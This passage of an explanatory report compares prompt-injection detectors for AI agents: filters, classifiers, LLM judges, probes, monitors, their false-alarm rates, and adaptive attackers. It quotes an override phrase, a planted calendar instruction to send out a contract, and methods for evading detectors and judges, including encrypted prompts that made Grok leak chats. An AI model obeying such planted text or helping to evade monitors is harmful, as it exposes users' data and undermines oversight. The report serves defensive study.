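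If the score is above the threshold, the software can drop the tool output or stop the task and ask a person (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). Dropping the output keeps the contract safe, but the assistant also loses the other Thursday entries and cannot answer the question. Stopping preserves the information, but someone has to be available to read the entry and notice the problem. Some systems instead cut out the suspicious sentence and pass on the rest, which requires the detector to locate that sentence. Others respond to an alarm by running a slower, more thorough check.

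Detectors differ mainly in what they assume an injection looks like, and each assumption leads to its own mistakes.

### Suspicious words and patterns

The simplest detector searches text for listed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and patterns, such as an order to send something followed by an email address. It raises an alarm either at the first match or when the points for all matches add up to a set threshold. It needs no AI model and uses almost no computing power.

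This method depends on attackers using recognisable wording. It may miss an injected request that politely asks someone to send over the contract before the meeting, and it may flag a harmless newsletter about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues needed reviewers to check their phrase matches because of such false positives.

Exact matching can also fail by accident. Liu first tried to label test data by searching for the exact text of each planted instruction. The data came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents. AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text when it formats a tool's results, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack. Attackers can avoid exact matches deliberately. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes attacks written in encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and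 digits that a model may still be able to decode.

A more advanced filter learns which words matter. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built one that gives each word in a tool output a value, *x*, which is higher for words that are frequent in that output but rare elsewhere. It then computes:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

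Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled attacks score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. A word such as "forward" might receive a positive weight and "agenda" a negative one.

Practical tools often combine detection methods. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compares LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, three open-source tools that use different combinations.

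### Small classifiers trained on examples

PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are small language models that produce a score instead of text. Their developers train them on texts labelled as injected or harmless, adjusting the parameters until the scores match the labels. These classifiers use word order and context, so they can catch an instruction that contains no listed phrase.

The classifier receives only the tool output, not the employee's request. Both models read up to 512 tokens at a time. In Liu's tests, Prompt Guard 2 scored longer texts in segments and the highest score counted, whereas PIGuard received a shortened version and would therefore miss any instruction beyond the cut. These classifiers need little computing power because they are small, with between 71 and 279 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the general-purpose models that Liu also tested.

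A classifier of this kind relies on new injections and harmless tool outputs resembling their counterparts in its training data. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to change a password, and the tool returns the message "Password updated." inside a small data record. PIGuard gave this output a score of 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction. The format of tool outputs is probably part of the reason, since PIGuard raised far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo when Liu removed the field names from the records.

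### A second language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also screen tool outputs, with the user's request as context. Liu gave such a model the user's request, the tool's name and up to 6,000 characters of the tool's output. Liu asked it whether the output contained text meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and instructed it to answer "No" for ordinary requests between people.

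The judge must reply "Yes" or "No", but Liu took the score from the probabilities behind the reply:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. A security team can choose a threshold for this score. Each check takes about a second, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

The calendar entry is much easier to judge alongside the user's request, because finding out where a meeting is does not require sending anyone a contract. Without the request, a judge can do little except treat every instruction as suspect. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge that lacks the request. The prompt tells the model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and defines a text as unsafe if it contains instructions, a definition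 that covers even a colleague's reminder to bring a laptop on Thursday.

Liu's prompt is written for injections that add an action or task. It does not clearly cover injections that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in Base64. A broader question might cover them, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives a model a trivial task and checks whether the tool output stops the model from completing it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most elaborate versions.

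The detector generates a random seven-character key, such as Q7RM2XK. It tells a separate test model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the calendar entries. The entries pass if the key appears in the model's output. Otherwise, the detector assumes that the model followed an instruction in the entries, and flags them. There is no threshold to adjust. The key has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could plant an instruction to print it.

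*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found that the test missed injections that failed to override its instruction to repeat the key. An ordinary model may resist such an injection and repeat the key, so the detector passes the entry on to an agent that may be less resistant. DataSentinel therefore trains the test model to be unusually easy to hijack.

The training is a game between a simulated attacker and the defender. Let *K* be the test model's error in repeating the key, which is small when it succeeds. Let *T* be the agent's error in performing the attacker's task, which is small when the attack works. The attacker changes the planted text to minimise:

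*K* + *αT*

A low value means that the text passes the test and still hijacks the agent. The defender then adjusts the test model to minimise:

−(average *K* on injected texts) + *β* × (average *K* on clean texts)

The first term rewards the test model for failing to repeat the key when the input contains an injection, and the second rewards it for repeating the key when the input contains no injection. The constants *α* and *β* set the balance between the two terms. Training alternates between the two sides for a fixed number of rounds, so the test model trains on attacks designed to get past it.

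DataSentinel relies on an injection diverting a model from its task. Suppose an assistant sorts spam, and a spammer adds a few innocuous words that change the verdict to "not spam". These words give no instruction, so the test model repeats the key as usual and the detector misses the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's.

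Harmless instructions can cause the opposite error. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DataSentinel may flag users' harmless queries because they contain instructions. The test was somewhat unfair, because DataSentinel is designed to screen data, not users' queries, which usually contain instructions. But a calendar entry with directions for joining a video call could cause the same problem.

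### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The layers also compute attention weights, which control how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. A detector can use either, but only if the defender has access to the model's internals. In practice, the defenders with this access are companies that develop their own models or run open ones on their own servers.

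A linear probe is the simplest detector of this kind. It takes the hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply and applies the same formula as the word filter, with the numbers in the hidden state replacing the word values. This adds almost no computation because the agent computes the hidden state anyway. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

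A probe trained to separate examples with and without injections can learn other differences between the two groups, as Kale and Vishwanath showed. In the usual training data, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the tool output longer. A simple formula using only seven numbers describing position and length separated the groups nearly as well as the probes did. When the researchers removed the injection but kept the rest of the conversation, probes trained in the usual way still flagged most cases. They also flagged most harmless notes, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. To stop probes from relying on position or formatting, the researchers added training examples from the same points in conversations but without an injection, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks.

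Another method, Attention Tracker, measures how much attention the model gives to the user's instruction. It uses attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own weights) identified beforehand as shifting their focus away from the instruction during an attack. Its detection score rises as these heads' attention to the instruction falls. Such a shift is not always a bad sign, because an employee who tells the assistant to follow the steps in a set-up guide wants it to focus on the guide.

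*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal methods on the same attacks and found that they do not all measure the same thing. PIShield, a probe trained to detect injected text, was better at recognising attacks that failed, while Attention Tracker was better at recognising attacks that succeeded. This is probably because a blatant injection is easy for a model both to detect and to refuse. For the calendar entry, a signal that injected text is present would help a security team decide whether to delete the invitation from everyone's calendar, and a signal that the text is influencing the assistant would help the team decide whether to halt it.

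A team also cannot rely on the agent to protect itself when its hidden state indicates an attack. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 cases. In 47% of those cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. The probe's alarm therefore has to trigger a response outside the model.

### PVDetector and requests outside an agent's purpose

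Many agents have a narrow purpose. Recipe Master, a test agent in the PVDetector study, may answer questions about recipes and must refuse everything else. PVDetector checks the model's hidden state for signs that a request falls outside the agent's purpose.

To set up PVDetector, the defender collects about 30 pairs of requests. One request in each pair is outside the agent's purpose, such as asking for a reason to recycle, and the other is within it, such as asking how to make a cake. The model processes both with the same system prompt, and PVDetector records the hidden state at the last token in every layer. It subtracts the state for the permitted request from the state for the forbidden one, then averages the differences over the pairs. The result for each layer is a direction, **v**, in which hidden states tend to move when a request breaks the agent's rules. When the researchers converted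 these directions into words, the results included "sorry", "cannot", "outside" and "irrelevant".

A new request with hidden state **h** gets this score in each layer:

*s* = (**h** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖

The score measures how far **h** extends in the direction of **v**. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If **v** is (3, 4), its length ‖**v**‖ is 5. A request with hidden state (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, and one with hidden state (0.5, 0) scores 0.3. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that separate the original pairs at least as well as the final layer does. It raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold set on harmless requests, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

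The method works because an attack weakens this signal without removing it. In one example, an attacker told Recipe Master that its restrictions no longer applied and asked about recycling. The agent answered but added that the topic was outside its original scope.

PVDetector's assumption suits a recipe agent much better than an office assistant. Sending documents is part of an office assistant's job, so the planted request for the contract might look normal. Even Recipe Master could process a web page with an instruction to recommend one brand of butter in every recipe, which might also look normal. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also put their attacks in the user's request, not in tool output, so we cannot tell from their results how well the method would handle the calendar entry.

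### AgentWatcher, step by step

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with a judge. It is designed for agents that have read so much text that a planted sentence is hard to find. It starts from what the agent is about to do and works backwards.

1. The assistant has read a month of calendar entries and several long emails. Its next output is a tool call that would send the contract to an outside address. AgentWatcher checks this call before it goes ahead.
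2. An attribution model receives the employee's request, all the tool outputs and the proposed call. For each token in the tool outputs, AgentWatcher calculates the average attention that it receives from the tokens of the call, across all layers and heads.
3. AgentWatcher moves a window of 10 tokens along the text and finds the position with the highest average. It uses a window because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, that gather information from the words around them. Individual words of the planted instruction may receive little.
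4. It keeps the 150 tokens before the window and the 50 after it, which makes it less likely to cut the instruction in half. It repeats the search until it has three separate passages, or 630 tokens in total. If the tool outputs are shorter than that, it keeps all of them.
5. A monitor model receives these passages, a one-sentence summary of the employee's request, the proposed call and a list of rules. It writes a short explanation and then "No", or "Yes" with a copy of the injected words. After a "Yes", the software can halt the agent and warn the employee.

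Ten of the rules describe what injections do, such as adding tasks, asking for secrets, misusing tools or posing as a system message. The planted sentence matches at least two of them, because it adds a task and tries to send out company data. Under three further rules for agents with tools, instructions do not count as an injection if the user's task requires them, if they lead to a tool call that the task requires, or if they come from a source the user named.

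The last exception is risky. An employee who asks about her calendar has arguably named it as a source, so a monitor that applied the exception literally would let through the sentence planted there. A security team can find this problem by reading the rules and the monitor's explanations, and can then rewrite the rule, which it couldn't do with only a classifier's score.

The researchers also trained the monitor on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections. When a text contained an injection, the monitor's reward depended on how closely the words it copied matched the injection. If it correctly answered "Yes" but copied the wrong passage, it received no reward, which discouraged lucky guesses.

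AgentWatcher assumes that the text behind an agent's action receives high attention weights and that written rules can identify it as malicious. High attention suggests influence but does not prove it. If the agent uses a closed model, the weights must come from a different model, which may give more weight to different passages. The rules can also fail on harmless text. In one test, a user wanted a pencil set, and the agent read an email from someone called Alice, who asked the recipient to buy her a light bulb and supplied her username and password. The monitor flagged the email because it requested an unrelated purchase through another person's account, but Alice's request was genuine. The agent should not have bought the bulb unless the user asked, but the alarm would also have interrupted the pencil order.

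*ActGuard* (2026) works backwards from an action in a similar way. At each step, the agent also lists the tools it is likely to need next. If it then chooses a tool not on the list, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for passages that favour the unexpected choice. If the tool was on the list, ActGuard checks where the details of the call came from, because an attacker might change only the address in a legitimate email task.

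### Why a judge can itself be injected

A judge also has to process the calendar entry, so it has the same weakness as the agent. An attacker can add a sentence addressed to the judge, such as a claim that the entry has already passed a security check. The attacker could also supply a misleading definition of prompt injection, or imitate the markers that show where the untrusted text ends.

AgentWatcher's search for influential passages does not remove this problem. An attacker can place a sentence aimed at the judge next to the instruction for the agent, so that both end up in the same extract. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested several such additions, and some attacks still succeeded. They attribute the low number to the markers around the untrusted text.

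A judge still makes the attacker's task harder, because the same text has to make the agent act and make the judge answer "No". If the judge has no tools, hijacking it can also do less damage, since it can only give a wrong verdict. A small classifier does not follow instructions, so an attacker cannot order it to answer "No" but can search for wording that it scores as harmless.

### Time per check and the order of checks

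The time a check takes largely determines how often an agent can run it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues timed the first four detectors below on the same type of graphics processor, using short requests to Recipe Master. AgentWatcher's developers timed it on different hardware, using AgentDojo tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Detector | What it uses | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
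| Prompt Guard 2 | The text alone | 0.05 |
| PVDetector | The agent's hidden states | 0.11 |
| DataSentinel | A test model's reply | 1.45 |
| Attention Tracker | The agent's attention weights | 1.59 |
| AgentWatcher | Attention weights and a monitor model's reasoning | 8.2 |

AgentWatcher recommends using its detector only before risky actions, such as running system commands or accessing passwords. Another solution is to put a fast detector in front of a slow one. If the slow detector takes one second per tool output, checking a million outputs takes about 278 hours. If the fast detector flags 2% of them, the slow one needs less than 6 hours. But the slow detector never receives attacks that the fast one misses, so a team should set the fast detector's threshold fairly low and accept some extra false alarms.

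## How often injection detectors are wrong

Developers often advertise a detector by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, but a detector with respectable accuracy can still be unusable. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compared published classifiers on a set of prompts, about two-thirds of which were attacks. A classifier from the company deepset caught every attack and had an accuracy of 73.0%, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. A program that labelled every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%.

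ProtectAI v2, a free classifier, had the highest accuracy in that comparison, at 93.6%. But when Liu tested it on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools, it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks.

### How Liu tested the detectors

Liu tested fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models used as judges. Most of the detectors were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The rest were released in 2026 and are designed for agents.

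To count false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are known to contain no attack. For each of its simulated tasks, AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks. Nobody had planted an attack in the simulated data, so every alarm was false.

To create the attacks, Liu filled each place where an outsider could write, such as a calendar event's description, with one of AgentDojo's ready-made injections and ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean version and as harmless if it was identical. The main test used three kinds of injection and produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

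Liu repeated the exercise on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu took some from InjecAgent, another research collection, and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

The third test was BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Detector developers often report results on it. Liu cites a November 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

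### Why the false-positive rate has to be fixed first

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo outputs but also flags 20.0% of the harmless ones. A detector with fewer false alarms would be far more useful, even if it caught fewer attacks. Liu therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, then measured how many attacks it caught. PIGuard's detection rate fell to 2.1%.

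The false-alarm rate has to be low because almost everything an agent reads is harmless, and one false alarm can stop a whole task. Even 1% is high for an agent that makes many tool calls. If false alarms were independent and each one stopped the task, a task with *n* tool outputs would finish with probability 0.99^*n*. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so about 3% of them would stop, compared with nearly 40% of tasks with 50 outputs.

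The first two columns of figures in the table use each detector's default threshold, and the last three show the share of attacks each detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
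| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1, 8B) | – | – | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |
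| Judge (Qwen 2.5, 7B) | – | – | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |

Four of the fifteen detectors would stop more than half of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. One of them, JasperLS, also flags nearly all ordinary text, such as emails and web pages, so a simple trial would reveal the problem. The other three flag less than 10% of such text. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA but nearly the worst on AgentDojo. A team that followed the Mozilla.ai comparison could therefore have deployed a filter that misses 98% of attacks or stops most of its agents' work, depending on the threshold. Horizon-Labs has the best results on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms.

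Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings by attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Neither result was statistically significant, though with only fifteen detectors the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. For rankings by false alarms on harmless tool outputs, the correlation was 0.67.

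Buyers can measure false alarms more easily than missed attacks, because the test needs no attacks. A team can record a few thousand outputs from its own tools, run a detector over them and count how many tasks the detector would have stopped.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. Liu's results use only attacks from the half of BIPIA that was missing from that data, but including the other half only raises PIGuard's score from 95.1% to 97.9%. Both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables, so training on one half prepares a detector well for the other.

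PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, though as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard was no better at catching these attacks on τ-bench, where it caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. By contrast, Liu found no attacks from any of the three tests in five public datasets used to train Horizon-Labs, but those datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

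Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs in the same form as its training inputs. The PIGuard comparison supports this well, but only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs disclose enough to audit. Sheltron is harder to fit to this conclusion, because its developers say they trained it on agent data, yet it caught 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. "Agent data" evidently covers quite different formats.

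Detection rates also depend on the purpose of the attack. Some BIPIA attacks ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 (an older Meta model) caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% of one group of attacks involving code but only 1% of attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's question. Liu's prompt did not clearly cover attacks of this second kind, and Liu did not try other wordings.

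Several features of the study make the detectors look better than they are. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, whereas a company has to choose one in advance. The 82.2% and 100% for Horizon-Labs therefore come from two different thresholds. On AgentDojo, 1% of the harmless outputs is about six outputs, so a few unusual ones can change a result a lot. The 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks were public and fixed. Real tool outputs are also messier than simulated ones, and the study leaves out commercial detectors that run only on their makers' servers. The ranking of Horizon-Labs above PIGuard for agent work is probably reliable, but the 82.2% figure is much less so.

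### The share of alarms that are real

A security analyst wants to know how likely an alarm is to be a real attack. The analyst can't calculate this from the detector's false positive and false negative rates alone, because it also depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose a detector scans *N* inputs, and a share *r* of them contain an attack. Let *d* be the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. There are *rN* attacks, and the detector flags *d* × *rN* of them. There are (1 − *r*)*N* harmless inputs, and it flags *f* × (1 − *r*)*N*. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes *N*:

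share of alarms that are real = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

When attacks are rare, *r* is tiny and 1 − *r* is almost 1, so false alarms dominate unless *f* is tiny as well.

The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues shows how bad this can get. It confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages. The researchers considered using machine-learning detectors for the search and rejected them as too expensive at that scale. Suppose they had used one anyway, with the 82.2% detection rate of Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo and a false-positive rate of 1%:

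- true alarms: 0.822 × 9,676 ≈ 8,000
- false alarms: 0.01 × 1.2 billion ≈ 12 million

About one alarm in 1,500 would be real. Checking the false ones at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of one person's working time.

This calculation combines figures from different studies. Nobody has tested the Horizon-Labs detector on these pages, and it may do better or worse on the web than it did on simulated bank records. The scan also undercounts injections, but even if the true number of affected pages were a hundred times higher, only about 6% of alarms would be real.

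Half of the alarms are real when *f* = *dr* / (1 − *r*). For the web scan, *f* is then about 1 in 150,000.

Security teams faced this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small hypothetical network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are. At the lower false-positive rate, catching 70% of the attack records instead of all of them only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

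Axelsson acknowledges that he assumed the frequencies, but the arithmetic does not depend on the technology. He also expected that if only a small share of alarms were real, the person on duty would learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old lore that the best time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff have got used to it going off by mistake.

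Existing tests are too small to show that an injection detector has a false-positive rate anywhere near as low as 1 in 150,000. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but its true rate could still be close to 1%. If outputs are independent, a detector with a 0.9% false-positive rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.991^339 ≈ 0.05). On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs did flag 0.7% of the harmless outputs. At the same 5% threshold, ruling out a rate worse than 1 in 150,000 would take about 450,000 clean outputs without a false alarm.

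### Narrower streams

Few agents read the whole web. A recruitment assistant, for example, reads CVs, which job applicants have an obvious motive to tamper with. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged hidden text meant to influence screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%. The American staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

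In over 90% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues found, this hidden text was professional content, such as extra skills, meant to match keyword searches rather than to give instructions. Applicants were already hiding such content in 2019. Going by the proportions the researchers report, only about 0.07% of the CVs contained hidden instructions to a model.

The same assumed detector, with 82.2% detection and 1% false alarms, gives very different results in these streams.

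| What the agent reads | Share with an attack | True alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in the scan | 0.0008% | 0.07 | 100 | 0.07% |
| CVs, hidden instructions only | 0.07% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| CVs, any hidden manipulation (hireEZ) | 1% | 82 | 99 | 45% |
| CVs, any hidden text (ManpowerGroup) | 10% | 822 | 90 | 90% |

A recruiter could accept the share of false alarms in the bottom two rows, because nearly half or more of the alarms are real and the analyst only has to open the file and look for hidden text. But these figures hold only if the detector recognises hidden lists of skills as well as it recognises AgentDojo's instructions, which it almost certainly would not.

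Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 real CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but it also flagged more than nine-tenths of the harmless CVs, so only 0.9% of its alarms were real. PromptGuard caught only 5 of the 100, though 45.5% of its 11 alarms were real. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to classify the text, caught 7 of the 100.

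It is a little unfair to blame an injection detector for missing a hidden list of skills, which contains no instruction, but the list still deceives the employer. The researchers' own method uses a better signal. It first looks for text that a person couldn't see because it is tiny or nearly the same colour as the page, and a language model then judges only those passages. Manual checks suggest that 86.1% of its alarms are real, and it costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. Monitoring a narrow stream of documents, such as CVs, helps because attacks are more common there and the defender knows enough about the documents to look for something more specific than suspicious wording.

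It is less clear how many cases the method misses. The researchers also built a slower method that compares an image of each page with its extracted text. They inspected 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both methods had marked as clean and found nothing hidden. By the reasoning used for Horizon-Labs, 100 clean results are compatible with missed cases in up to 3% of those CVs, or about 1,800, compared with about 720 cases that the two methods found. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat their 1% figure as a lower bound.

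### Attackers who adapt

All of these detection rates are for attackers who do not react to the defence. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and keeps changing the attack until it gets through, is a much harder test.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran this test on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Among the detectors, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. DataSentinel was trained against a simulated attacker, but the researchers could still redirect the model it protected about as well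 as if that model had no defence.

More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selection of scenarios, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

These conditions were unusually favourable for an attacker. The automated search received the detector's score after every attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not. The researchers also used plenty of computing power, because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took.

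*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker. This automated attacker is not told which defence is in place, is told only whether an attack worked, and has six rounds to revise its attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. Attack success rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages from tool outputs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, success against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

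PIGuard stopped every attack in AutoDojo, but Liu found that it catches only 2.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo. The difference is probably due to the detection threshold, since Liu limited false alarms to 1% and AutoDojo set no limit. Ma and colleagues report that PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, depending on the model. A filter that removes enough of what agents read to cause this drop will also remove most attacks.

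The user's request also made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of the revised attacks got past PIGuard when users spelled out exactly what they wanted, compared with 54.2% when users left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In the second case, the attacker's text can pass as ordinary content, so a filter that searches for instructions aimed at the agent has little to find. This case matters because people tend to use agents to avoid spelling everything out.

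Sometimes the detector cannot read the attack. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described a demonstration by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. He used encrypted instructions on a web page to make Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, leak users' chats and personal information. Scanners typically inspect text as it arrives, without decrypting it, but Grok decrypted the instructions. Better training on suspicious wording would not have helped the scanner, because the wording was encrypted. The attack still worked two months after Grok's makers had learned of the weakness.

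### Whether an imperfect filter is still worth having

Defenders of detectors reasonably reply that a detector can stop most attackers even if experts can evade it, and that a failed attack may alert someone. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also value defences of this kind as one layer among several. But they object that a defence "reduces incidents; it does not bound them" if it fails more and more often under repeated attempts.

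The reply contains two claims, that filters make attacks more expensive and that they give early warning. Each needs its own evidence.

AutoDojo provides mildly encouraging evidence that detectors make attacks harder. Given six rounds against GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with ProtectAI. However, part of this reduction occurs because the detectors impair the agent, so it completes fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

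A fair test would give the same attacker the same budget with and without the filter, and set the filter's threshold so that the agent still completes nearly all its ordinary work. It would report how many attempts the attacker needs before the first success. A rise in the typical number from 3 to 300 would substantially deter attackers, but a rise from 3 to 6 would matter very little, because a language model can write the extra attempts for pennies. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) has most of what this test needs. It starts with an injection found on a real web page and lets an automated attacker revise it after each failure, until the attack works or a fixed number of attempts runs out.

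The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the attacker can practise. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, cite a large competition in which attacks did not carry over easily between open models and the most advanced commercial ones. An attack rehearsed on an open model may therefore fail against the real target. Detectors offer less of this protection, because anyone can download the fifteen that Liu tested, some after accepting a licence, and practise privately on an exact copy.

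Private practice also weakens the claim about early warning. If a detector has an 82.2% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes five attempts against the live system has a more than 99.9% chance of triggering at least one alarm. An attacker who has rehearsed on a copy may need only one attempt and trigger no alarm. Early warning is therefore most likely to work against careless attackers, whom the filter is also most likely to block. It could still be valuable, for example if a careless attempt reveals that someone has started targeting the finance department.

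*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that, for conventional systems, investigating every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all defeats the purpose. It proposes policies that build a waiting time into the response. A team using an injection detector might similarly wait for a second alarm about the same sender before investigating, but this works only if the false alarms are fairly random, and many are not. PIGuard would flag the same harmless password confirmation every time it appeared, so the tenth alarm would add no evidence to the first. The team can at least identify harmless messages that the detector keeps flagging and exempt them.

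To show that a filter gives early warning, an organisation would have to record whether an alarm came before the damage in each confirmed attack, and how long staff took to respond. It could also add harmless test attacks to its agents' normal traffic at random times and see how many the staff notice. None of the studies here reports such figures.

The closest thing to field evidence comes from the CVs. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the share of CVs with hidden text in hireEZ's candidate-matching system fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers started to look for hidden text, which would be the kind of deterrence that defenders of filters have in mind. But the number of such CVs still grew, because applications grew faster than the share fell. The detection rate would also have fallen if applicants had learned to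 hide their text better.

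## Monitoring and limiting what an agent does

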